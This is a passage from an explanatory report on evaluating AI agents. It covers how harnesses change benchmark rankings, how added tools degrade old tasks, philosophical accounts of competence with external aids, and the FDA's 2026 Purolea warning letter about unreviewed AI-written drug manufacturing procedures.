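| Terra's lead | +2.6 | −10.6 | −13.2 |

Terra leads by 2.6 points when each model runs in its own harness, but Opus leads by 10.6 when both run in the generic one. Switching to the generic harness lowers Terra's score by 9.8 points and raises Opus's by 3.4, an interaction of 13.2 points in Opus's favour. A company that chose Terra from the left-hand column and then ran it in the generic harness would have picked the weaker agent.

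Each model's "own harness" is a different program, so the design is not fully crossed. Terra's fall might mean that its own harness is unusually good or that the generic one suits it badly. Running Terra in Opus's harness and Opus in Terra's would help distinguish these explanations.

The analysis doesn't report a margin of error, the number of tasks or the number of runs. All twelve of its percentages are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 runs per figure. If each figure came from 500 independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 8 points either way, and chance would be unlikely to explain all 13.2 points.

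But Terra and Opus are also the extremes among 13 models. Terra ties for the largest loss, and Opus does best in the generic harness relative to its own. Even if changing the harness affected all 13 models equally, random variation would leave about 10 points between the most and least affected, and 13 points or more roughly one time in ten. These figures are rough because using the same tasks in both harnesses would reduce that variation. The example shows how to calculate an interaction, but confirming the reversal requires a second test of just these two models.

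### Whether a score can belong to a model alone

Some researchers conclude that a score measures only a model and harness together, so a ranking of models means little unless it names the harness. The best evidence comes from studies that run the same models in several harnesses and find that their ranking changes. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares model-harness pairs on three tests of command-line and professional work. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude beats GPT in the OpenHands harness but loses to it in the other three configurable harnesses. In one of these, Pi, Claude trails by 30 percentage points, or about 19 tasks.

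Testing each model in its own company's harness doesn't solve the problem, because that harness isn't always the model's best. In the same study, Claude Code is Claude's best harness on two of the tests but trails OpenHands on Terminal-Bench, and Codex never gives GPT its highest score. For most models, the best harness changes from one test to another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) runs every model in seven harnesses on 300 tasks to identify which advantages persist across kinds of work and which reverse.

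How much the harness matters also depends on the model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) runs three models in seven harnesses on programming tasks, three times each. A harness called nanobot trails the best one by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An automatically improved harness scored higher with all three models. However, it was improved using feedback from the same tasks later used to test it, so it may have absorbed some of the answers, as a skill file can. The researchers warn against treating the gain as a fair win.

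*How good is your harness?* estimates that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. That estimate depends on which models and harnesses are compared. Adding a very poor harness would make the choice of harness seem more important, and adding a very weak model would do the same for the choice of model.

An evaluator can still say that one model is better than another at a class of tasks if its lead holds across several quite different harnesses. In Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents*, Opus 5 solves 73.8% of tasks in Snowflake's own harness and Sonnet 5 solves 56.6%. In Claude Code, Opus's score drops by about 4 points and Sonnet's stays level, so Opus's lead shrinks from about 17 points to 13. Each exact score depends on the combination of model and harness, but Opus leads in both harnesses.

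### Whether strong models need special software

The opposing view is that a strong model needs little more than a command line and a simple loop. Among the 13 models in Ramp's test, those with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to lose fewer points in the generic harness. The trend just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and micjm reports that index scores account for about 30% of the variation in points lost. But Terra lost 9.8 points, while Muse Wonder, which scored one point lower on the index, lost 0.8.

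Controlled comparisons of coding harnesses give this view better support. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study that ran five models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the simple mini-SWE-agent. On nearly 500 programming tasks, the most elaborate and the simplest harness had success rates equivalent to within 5 points, although the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of results, the same as rerunning an unchanged agent. Cost per task still varied as much as threefold across harnesses.

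In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private tasks in each company's own harness and in a neutral one. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | Own harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

GPT-5.5 leads in both columns, and the interaction is only about 2.5 points, but the intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equally good. Opus's average also combines opposite effects. With its own harness, Opus scored 9.0 points lower on 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs a new test, but it shows how large differences can cancel out in an average near zero.

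Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses and also found small gaps in success, of 0 to 8 points. Only the largest gap was clearly different from zero, but with 50 tasks the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Harness makers report mixed results about strong models too. In Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, Opus 5 had matching pass rates in four harnesses on 65 of the company's own programming tasks. But in its data-engineering test, Opus 5 lost 4 points in Claude Code, while the weaker Sonnet 5 lost none. Snowflake sells a harness, so it has an interest in these comparisons.

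Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict any general claim that strong models don't depend on their harness. Most of the disagreement disappears if strong models need information from the harness but not elaborate instructions. Even simple coding harnesses usually show the model its earlier commands and their output, but the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 withheld the model's earlier reasoning, which the model needed in long games. *Finding the Right Fit* supports this explanation, because models started almost all repairs to their work themselves, but the result often depended on whether the harness returned a failure in a form the model could use.

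An evaluator can test the explanation in a single harness by changing one feature at a time, such as retained reasoning, compaction or full error messages. OpenAI reported only the combined gain from its two settings, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

### When new tools break old tasks

A harness also changes after a company starts using it, as staff add tools and procedures. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can still do their old tasks after such additions. The model stays the same, and everything an old task required remains available.

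The test adds one kind of help at a time, either tools, skill files or specialist agents that handle part of a job. It starts with the most commonly needed items and adds rarer ones over three to six stages. Each task first appears at the earliest stage where the agent has everything the task requires, and it doesn't change after that. At every later stage, a fresh agent attempts the new tasks and all the earlier ones. The test has 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skill files and 62 specialist agents.

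Performance on earlier tasks often fell as the choice grew. The paper's opening figure gives drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skill files and 46.4% for specialist agents. These appear to be relative changes, like the paper's main measure of retention, rather than percentage points. On this scale, an agent that went from solving 40% of tasks to 30% would have dropped by 25%. The project's web page, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, gives 34.7% as the largest drop, also for specialist agents. The two figures conflict unless they measure different things, so the size of the drop is less certain than the fact that performance fell.

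Adding tools creates more possible wrong calls, and agents often don't open the right skill file. Specialist agents are the hardest to manage because the lead agent in this test has no tools of its own, so it has to choose the right specialists, explain the work to them and combine their results. The drop for specialist agents therefore measures how well the lead agent delegates as well as how easily it is distracted.

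Ke and colleagues let some agents carry memories, learned procedures or revised prompts from stage to stage, but learning from experience did not reliably help. Methods that preserved old abilities often made agents worse at using new ones, and vice versa. For example, an agent's note to "use the order lookup for every refund" may be right when written but wrong once the shop adds a special refund tool.

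A company should therefore rerun its old tasks, with and without the addition, whenever it adds a tool, procedure or specialist. Suppose the shop's agent solves 80 of 100 questions, then solves only 72 of those 80 after the shop adds a gift-card tool. Some of the eight failures might have happened without the tool, because agents don't give the same results every time. Counting only the old successes also misses any old failures that have become successes. A fair comparison uses the success rates on all 100 questions, with several runs of each configuration. If the rate is lower with the tool, the shop can hide it on return questions and test again.

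### What a score report has to state

A reader can compare two scores only if both reports describe the whole configuration. The table lists what to state besides the exact model version, with example entries for a hypothetical test of the shop's agent.

| Item | What to state | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Name, version, memory settings and retries | Version 3.2, keeps earlier reasoning, retries a failed call once |
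| Tools | Every tool available and what it may do | Order lookup, policy search, opening a return, no refunds |
| Budget | Reasoning effort and limits on tokens, steps and time | Medium effort, 30 steps, five minutes |
| Supplied text | Instructions, documents and skill files | Returns policy of 1 September, 60 skill files, loading left to the agent |
| Runs | Number of tasks, runs per task and treatment of broken runs | 100 questions, five runs each, timeouts count as failures |

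The budget needs particular care because it can change while the test's name stays the same. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* raised its limit from 250 steps to 500 for newer models, so a newer model's lead over an older one may come partly from the extra steps. The report should also state what happens at the limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* makes a model submit its current work once it has used 2 million uncached tokens or 20 million cached ones. Arjmandi's tests cancelled 81 runs that reached the time limit, and 22 of those had already produced a correct solution. Grading the work from cancelled runs measures whether the agent can solve the problem, whereas counting those runs as failures also requires it to finish on time.

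Epoch AI's page on DeepSWE, another coding test, is a good example of how to report runs. Epoch AI names the harness and the reasoning effort, and each configuration attempts the full set of tasks four times. Timeouts and context-window failures count against the agent, but faults in the provider's service do not. The data also include the average cost, output tokens and number of steps, which matter when two agents have similar success rates.

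If the agent runs each task several times, the report can also show how consistently it succeeds. Opus 5 solved an average of 73.8% of Snowflake's data-engineering tasks per attempt, but solved only 64.1% of them on all three attempts.

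## Whether reliance on outside help counts as competence

Suppose the electronics shop's agent answers nearly every return question correctly when the returns policy is in its context, but does little better than guessing when it isn't. Two people could see both results and still disagree about whether the agent is competent at handling returns, because they disagree about what competence is. Philosophers argued over versions of that question long before language models existed, and three answers are relevant here.

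According to the unaided view, a model's competence is only what it can do without documents, tools or procedures. The main argument for this view is that aids are sometimes unavailable. A model can use its own knowledge anywhere, whereas the shop's agent loses most of its ability when the policy search breaks down. But hardly any worker meets this standard. A shop assistant can't know when a customer's laptop arrived without looking it up, and nobody considers her less competent for it.

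The system view allows a model and its aids to be competent together, even if neither is competent alone. Customers deal with the whole configuration and care whether its answers are right. The view is hardest to defend when an aid supplies the answers. In one SkillsBench task, Claude passed every run with a skill file that was in effect an answer key, but few people would call the pair competent. A defender can reply that competence covers a class of tasks and that this pair would fail at the next one. That reply fails if the file is long enough to cover every task in the class.

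On the use view, competence lies in how an agent uses its aids. Agents given the same help do not succeed equally often, so success must depend partly on the agent. This view is hardest to defend when an aid is always right and always available. An agent that copies its answers from a flawless calculator never fails, but on the use view, it would not count as competent.

### A rulebook for every question

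Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined written rules that cover a whole task. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he doesn't know. Rules in English tell him how to match the symbols by shape and which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are a story, background information and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

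The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that this system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that his head would contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle objects that their only reason for believing this is that the answers are right, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. His opponents can similarly object that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether a system he carries out understands it.

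Memorisation is also a problem for the unaided view. If Searle is right, moving the rules from paper into the man's head adds no understanding. A model that answers without documents may likewise have memorised the text in training. Testing it without documents shows much more about where the information was stored than about how well the model understands it.

Searle asks about understanding and sets reliability aside by assuming that the answers are always good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding. A shop manager could accept this and still need to know how many customers get the right answer.

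The manager also can't assume that the rulebook is perfect. If someone swapped two pages of Searle's rulebook, he would hand out wrong answers without noticing, because he doesn't understand the symbols. A Chinese speaker would notice many of the errors. Tests with corrupted documents and tools can therefore reveal a weakness that doesn't show when the help is perfect. They can't settle Searle's own question about understanding, because a longer rulebook could include rules for spotting swapped pages.

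### Why a rule needs someone to apply it

However long a rulebook is, someone has to apply it. The classic illustration is Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise has him write it down, accepts it and still withholds the conclusion. Achilles then needs another statement linking all three to the conclusion, and then another. Months later they have more than a thousand, and the Tortoise has accepted every rule without using any of them to draw the conclusion.

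In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position or how to apply it. Extra rules about when to use each maxim would not help, since he would have to apply those too. At some point, a person must apply a rule without consulting another one. Ryle calls this ability knowing how, and argues that no amount of knowing that something is the case can replace it.

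The agents that broke a handbook's rules and then cited the relevant sections resemble this chess player. Ryle's argument also implies a limit to what a company can achieve by writing more files. The shop could add a procedure for choosing among its 60 procedures, but the model would still have to interpret that procedure unaided.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the argument as three assumptions that lead to an absurd result:

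- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
- Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating that fact.

Ryle's followers argue that knowing how to do something is not the same as knowing a fact. If it were, and if using that knowledge required contemplating the fact, nobody could ever begin to act. Contemplating is something a person does, so it would require knowing how to contemplate. That would be knowledge of another fact, which the person would have to contemplate first, and so on without end.

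Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the other two premises are the weak ones. Only intentional actions use know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a clumsy person who trips does not. Contemplating a fact need not be intentional, so it need not require know-how, and the regress stops. People can also use knowledge without deliberately thinking about it, as a driver does when braking at a red light. Knowing how to do something can then be knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. Stanley's *Know How* (2011) argues that this seems odd only because people imagine factual knowledge as purely contemplative, when it bears directly on action.

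The reply defeats that version of the regress, but another version fits agents better. Someone can choose a maxim for a situation well or badly, with or without deliberating. If choosing well always takes know-how, and know-how is always knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. Defenders of Stanley's position answer that a good choice may be evidence of know-how without being guided by further know-how, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. The dispute remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate misreads Ryle.

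### Whether a text can pass on know-how

A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but might still be unable to swim. Philosophers who treat know-how as factual knowledge usually respond that the beginner doesn't know the fact in a practical way. Critics find that notion obscure, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it does not solve the problem.

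Carlotta Pavese defends the notion of knowing something practically and compares it to having a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can already carry out and combine. If she is right, a text could give an agent know-how immediately, as long as the model could execute every step. The flood-risk task in SkillsBench looks like such a case, because agents almost always failed it until they had skill files that named the method and the code, and nobody retrained the models in between. This counts against Ryle's claim that teachers can tell students facts but have to instil methods through practice. The runs that still failed with the files fit his view better, if the agents had read the files and misapplied them.

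Recent work on agents has adopted Ryle's vocabulary. *SoK* (Jiang et al., 2026) describes skill files as an agent's procedural memory, which stores how to act, and contrasts them with memories of facts and events. It draws on ACT-R, a theory of human thinking in which an expert's procedural memory consists of action patterns that start automatically when their conditions are met. The comparison fits a script that an agent runs unchanged, but it fits written instructions less well because the model has to open the file, interpret it and decide whether it applies. For Ryle, the file would be a statement of the method, and the know-how would be whatever enables the model to apply it. He thought that people extract such statements from existing practices.

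### Otto's notebook

The strongest support for the system view comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares two people who walk to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, where he writes down what he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. The notebook does for him what memory does for her, and they see no good reason to treat the two differently merely because the notebook is outside his head.

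"The Extended Mind" also considers the view that only unaided abilities count, which it calls the Naked Mind, and agrees that the abilities people carry everywhere are of interest in their own right. But it argues that reliable access is what matters. Brains also fail at times, such as during sleep or drunkenness, and nobody concludes that a sleeping person has lost her beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers find Otto's case convincing because of four features, although they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table applies these features to two of the shop agent's sources.

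| Feature | Otto's notebook | Returns policy in every context | Page found by web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Yes | Usually, but the model may answer from memory | Only if the agent searches |
| It is easy to get at | Yes | Yes | Depends on the search |
| He accepts its contents automatically | Yes | Usually | Often |
| He consciously accepted them in the past | Yes | The shop's staff did, but the agent did not | No |

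The policy is fairly similar to the notebook, but the web page is not. Clark and Chalmers doubt that the internet would qualify for most people. Skill files that the model can choose whether to open fit the first feature poorly, since agents often leave suitable files unopened.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, critics of the extended mind, object that Clark and Chalmers confuse influencing a process with being part of it. A mathematician's pencil helps her calculate, but that doesn't mean the pencil thinks. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook mean something only because people agree on how to read them.

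The argument about meaning is little help in judging an AI agent, because it is disputed whether a model's internal states have any meaning of their own. If they have none, the argument excludes the model along with its documents. The distinction between influencing a system and being part of it is more useful. Clark and Chalmers point out that a system's "behavioural competence will drop" if it loses an external component, just as it would if it lost part of its brain. A baseline run measures that drop, which can show that the agent depended on a document but not whether the document was part of a competent system or only something the agent used.

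### When automatic trust is a fault

Otto must accept his notebook's contents automatically for it to count as part of his mind, so a tool resembles the notebook less the more carefully an agent checks it. This requirement seems to conflict with good practice in testing tools, because an agent that adopts a planted error without question loses marks.

Separating belief from competence removes much of the conflict. Inga doesn't check her memory either, and if she remembers the wrong street, she has a false belief. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto whose notebook has the museum on 51st Street. He believes it is there and walks to the wrong place. Accepting the notebook automatically helps make the entry a belief, but it doesn't make him good at finding the museum.

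Automatic acceptance can also be conditional. People normally rely on memory until something doesn't fit, and Twin Otto would presumably begin to doubt his notebook when he reached 51st Street and found no museum. An agent with the same habit would use a plausible delivery date without checking it but stop at one in the future. Clark and Chalmers do not say this, and they give no firm answer on whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in. But their condition, if read this way, is compatible with a fair tool test, which penalises an agent only for errors it had some means of catching.

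Past acceptance also matters. Otto considered each entry when he wrote it down, so he has less need to check it later. The agent likewise has less need to check the shop's returns policy if a member of staff approved it before the agent could use it. A database reply is new at every call, so nobody has approved it. An agent can reasonably trust approved texts that seldom change, but should check new tool results more often, especially where a mistake would be serious.

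### What an agent knows and what it shows

Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists use "competence" more narrowly, for the internal knowledge behind an ability, and "performance" for what someone does with that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form, so her slip is an error of performance. If she can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because she doesn't know the language, she lacks competence.

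Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as they do in babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they look longer at objects floating unsupported than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall and that their clumsiness hides this knowledge. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a real difference in competence. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may prevent it from speaking English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

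Some help given to AI agents removes an obstacle, as when a harness stops discarding the model's earlier reasoning in a long game. Other help supplies knowledge the model lacks, such as a particular customer's delivery date. A skill file may do either. If the file is for flood frequency analysis, an evaluator can test this by asking the model, without the file, which distribution hydrologists in the United States use. If the model answers correctly but doesn't use that distribution when it does the task without the file, the file mainly prompts it to use knowledge it already has. If it can't answer, the file supplies the knowledge.

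Firestone, whose examples come mainly from image recognition, proposes three ways to make a comparison fair. An evaluator can place human limits on the machine, place the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, the evaluator could give the shop's agent and its staff the same policy page, the same order records and five minutes. Testing the agent from memory against a shop assistant with the handbook open would be unfair.

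*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, anthropofabulation, which is scoring a machine against an inflated picture of human ability. One example is comparing the agent to an imagined assistant who knows every return period by heart. The evaluator should measure how often real staff get the answer right, with and without the handbook, before deciding that the agent relies on it too much.

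*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024, revised December 2025) applies the distinction to language models. It warns against overlooking outside factors that prevent a model from showing what it knows, and against dismissing a model's method because people do the task differently. By the same reasoning, an agent that rereads the policy for every customer isn't less competent merely because an experienced human assistant would remember it.

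It is fair for evaluators to generalise less freely from machines than from people. *Performance and Competence*, a post on the blog Inframethodology, reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that when a person performs one sophisticated task well, observers can reasonably assume she can do many others, but that the same inference fails for machines. A human assistant who explains the 14-day rule correctly can probably also tell when a receipt is for a different product, but an evaluator has to test an AI agent on each task separately.

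### What professionals know without their checklists

Pilots and surgeons work from checklists, and few people think this makes them less competent. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has the team confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies, and later count the instruments. It contains no instructions on how to operate. The surgeon has to know that already, along with what to do when an answer on the list is unexpected.

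Pilots read checklists on every flight, but they learn the first steps for some emergencies by heart. If the cabin loses pressure, they put on their oxygen masks before opening the handbook. They also have to know when a checklist doesn't fit. In January 2009, a US Airways flight lost thrust in both engines below 3,000 feet, soon after taking off from New York. Investigators found that the airline's checklist for this emergency assumed a much higher altitude, and the crew did not have time to finish it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, before reaching that step in the checklist. He then landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

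Ryle held that written rules belong in manuals for novices and help only the half-trained. That seems wrong about pilots who still use checklists after decades of experience, unless checklists and manuals serve different purposes. A manual gives readers knowledge they lack, while a checklist helps people who already have the knowledge avoid forgetting a step. In Firestone's terms, the manual adds competence and the checklist improves performance.

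Skill files can work as checklists or as manuals, and baseline runs help to tell which. The files studied in *Demystifying Agent Skills* mostly worked like checklists, since they prevented set-up failures but raised the success rate only slightly. The flood-risk files worked more like a manual, since agents hardly ever succeeded without them. An evaluator can accept heavy use of a checklist as normal professional practice. An agent that depends on a manual is closer to a trainee, and its employer should expect it to need help with cases the manual doesn't cover.

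A pilot's employer can assume she knows much that the checklist leaves out, because she has passed examinations and flown under supervision. An agent has no equivalent qualification, so the evaluator has to test for that background knowledge directly.

### Five signs of competent use

These arguments support a practical version of the use view. Ryle's chess player fails because he doesn't see which maxim fits, so a competent agent has to choose the right aid. Twin Otto shows why it must also detect a bad one. The crew of the flight over New York had to adapt its procedure, so the agent must be able to do the same, and Brooks's warning means that an evaluator has to test it on new cases. No set of written aids covers everything, so the agent must also recognise when its aids don't cover a case. The table gives a test for each of these signs of competence in the shop's agent.

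| Sign | Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the right aid | A customer wants to "return" a laptop with a faulty hinge, which the warranty procedure covers | The agent loads the returns procedure because of the word |
| Detects a bad aid | The policy page allows 140 days for opened laptops and 30 for sealed ones | The agent accepts a return after four months |
| Adapts the aid | The procedure starts from an order number, but the customer has only a gift receipt that identifies the order | The agent insists on an order number |
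| Transfers to new cases | A new rule counts from the day the customer first switched the laptop on | The agent still counts from delivery |
| Stops when the aids run out | No document covers a laptop bought at a charity auction | The agent quotes 30 days from memory |

These five signs supplement ordinary reliability. An agent that shows all of them but gets a third of routine questions wrong isn't competent. As with the earlier tests, each sign needs a matching case where the opposite behaviour is right, such as an auction sale that a document does cover. The evaluator should report the five results separately, since good choices don't make up for accepting false policies.

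A shop can write some signs of judgement into its procedures. If the returns procedure includes a step for comparing the delivery date with the courier's record, an agent that catches a wrong date may only be following instructions. Catching the error is still useful, but to test for judgement, the evaluator should plant an error that no instruction covers, such as a delivery address in a country where the shop doesn't sell.

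Few jobs require all five signs equally. If staff choose the procedure and verify every record, the agent may need only to follow instructions and stop when the instructions don't fit the case. The shop can then call it reliable under those conditions, but shouldn't call it competent at handling returns in general.

Supporters of the unaided view would reject this standard, because an agent could show all five signs and know almost nothing about returns. They are right that this lack of knowledge matters in jobs where help may fail when it is dangerous to stop, as when a pilot needs oxygen and can't pause to look for the procedure. For such jobs, the evaluator should also test what the agent can do without aids. But in the shop, an agent that admits it can't find the policy and passes the customer to a colleague has done what a good assistant would do.

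Supporters of the system view would accept the five behaviours but object to requiring them of the agent. They would call the whole arrangement competent if a member of staff selects the right file and a separate program filters out bad records. That is a reasonable claim, and the evaluator can test it by running the five tests with the staff and the filter in place. A pass wouldn't show that the same agent is competent in another shop that has neither.

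## What regulators require before an AI-written procedure is used

In some kinds of work, the right people must approve a procedure before anyone may follow it, however good it is. In the United States, a drug manufacturer's quality control unit must approve every procedure that affects the quality of its products. That rule is much older than language models, but in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied it to a company that had not adequately reviewed the procedures AI agents wrote for it.

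### The Purolea case

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the site from 28 to 30 October 2025. The firm told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications (the limits a product must meet), its procedures, and its master production or control records, which are the templates staff follow and fill in for each batch.

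The investigators also found that the firm had not done process validation before distributing its drugs. Validation means gathering evidence that a process, run as written, reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. The firm replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required", in the words of FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). FDA cited the failure to review the AI's documents as a separate violation and gave the missing validation as an example of overreliance on AI.

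A reviewer can catch a wrong temperature in a draft by checking it against a reliable source, but to notice that a legal requirement is missing, the reviewer has to know the requirement already. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), suspected that nobody at the firm knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognise bad advice from an AI.

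If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for work these rules cover, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from the agent. This review will protect patients only if the quality unit does its job. FDA found that Purolea's unit had not made sure that staff followed procedures or that anyone reviewed batch records before drug release. FDA therefore also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

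### Approval, validation and records

FDA relied on two sections of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (c) of *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR) makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It makes no exception for any kind of author, so a draft by an AI agent needs the same approval as a draft by an employee.

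The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.100 Written procedures; deviations* (2019) requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve each production procedure, and the quality unit to then review and approve it. FDA accepted AI as an aid in creating documents and objected only to the lack of review, although the regulation could be read as ruling out AI drafts because it requires a department to do the drafting.

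FDA derives the duty to validate from section 211.100, which requires that procedures be designed to assure the quality of the drug but does not contain the word "validation". An agent that retrieved only this section could summarise it accurately without mentioning validation. If the regulator's interpretation of a regulation is in other documents, the agent needs those documents too.

After a procedure is approved, paragraph (b), reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 21.211.100 Written procedures; deviations*, requires staff to follow it, document the work as they do it, and record and justify any deviation. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the quality unit must check a batch's records against the approved procedures before the company releases the batch.

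Suppose an agent drafts a procedure for making a medicated cream, and the draft calls for 20 minutes of mixing. The company would then have to take these steps:

1. The production department reviews the draft, corrects it and approves it.
2. The quality unit approves or rejects it.
3. The company makes batches by this procedure and tests whether 20 minutes distributes the active ingredient evenly. If it takes 30, the company changes the procedure and both departments approve it again.
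4. Once the cream is in regular production, operators record each step as they carry it out, including any deviation and the reason for it.
5. The quality unit compares the records with the procedure before the company releases each batch.

The signatures in steps 1 and 2 can't replace the tests in step 3, because nobody can tell from reading a procedure whether 20 minutes of mixing is long enough. Section 211.100 also applies to changes to a procedure. Some agents revise their own skill files after each task, but an agent at this company could not shorten the mixing time to 15 minutes without both approvals, even if its records suggested that 15 was enough.

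FDA can act against a company that skips these steps and uses an unreviewed AI draft, even without finding an error in the draft or a fault in the drug. US law considers a drug "adulterated" if it isn't made according to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legal standard for how companies make medicines.

### How much the case establishes

The Purolea letter is better evidence about the firm's controls than about the AI. FDA did not publish any of the AI's documents or identify a specific error in them, and it redacted the details of the agent, apparently including its name. Readers can't tell which documents the agent had or what the firm asked it, including whether anyone asked about validation. The omission might be due to the model, to missing documents or to a narrow question. Richardson called the documents "completely inaccurate", which is a stronger claim than FDA made. She also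 guessed that the firm had used an ordinary commercial tool, and she recommended a closed system whose source materials the company knows. FDA did not discuss the agent's source materials.

Many of the other violations FDA found at Purolea had no stated connection with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors when open. The firm had released drugs without testing them for microbes. A firm with such poor controls might also have followed bad advice from a human consultant.

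Purolea had already stopped production, so the demand for human clearance applies only if it restarts, and FDA wanted notice before it did. The more immediate concern was products still on the market and within their expiry dates. FDA asked how the firm would verify that these met their specifications.

The letter is also a single case, and it states FDA's position, not a court's. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the earlier letters concerned whether particular AI systems were medical devices that FDA should regulate, and describes the Purolea letter as the first about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool.

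FDA has not specified how thorough the review must be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that a duty to review "any output" could cancel out much of the time AI saves. It suggests that companies might review less once they have shown that a tool is reliable. But without clear guidance, quality staff have little reason to do so, since FDA may hold them responsible for what they miss. The article also quotes Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, as saying that an "expert" in the quality unit must clear the output before anyone acts on it. The letter requires only an "authorized" person, who might not be an expert, and Davis's remark is not a regulation.

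### The European Union's draft

The European Union may restrict language models more tightly. *Annex 22* is a draft of a new annex on AI for the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicine inspectorates, jointly consulted on it from July to October 2025.

The draft covers AI in critical applications, which it defines as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical work, companies may use them if adequately qualified and trained staff take responsibility for making sure the output suits its purpose.

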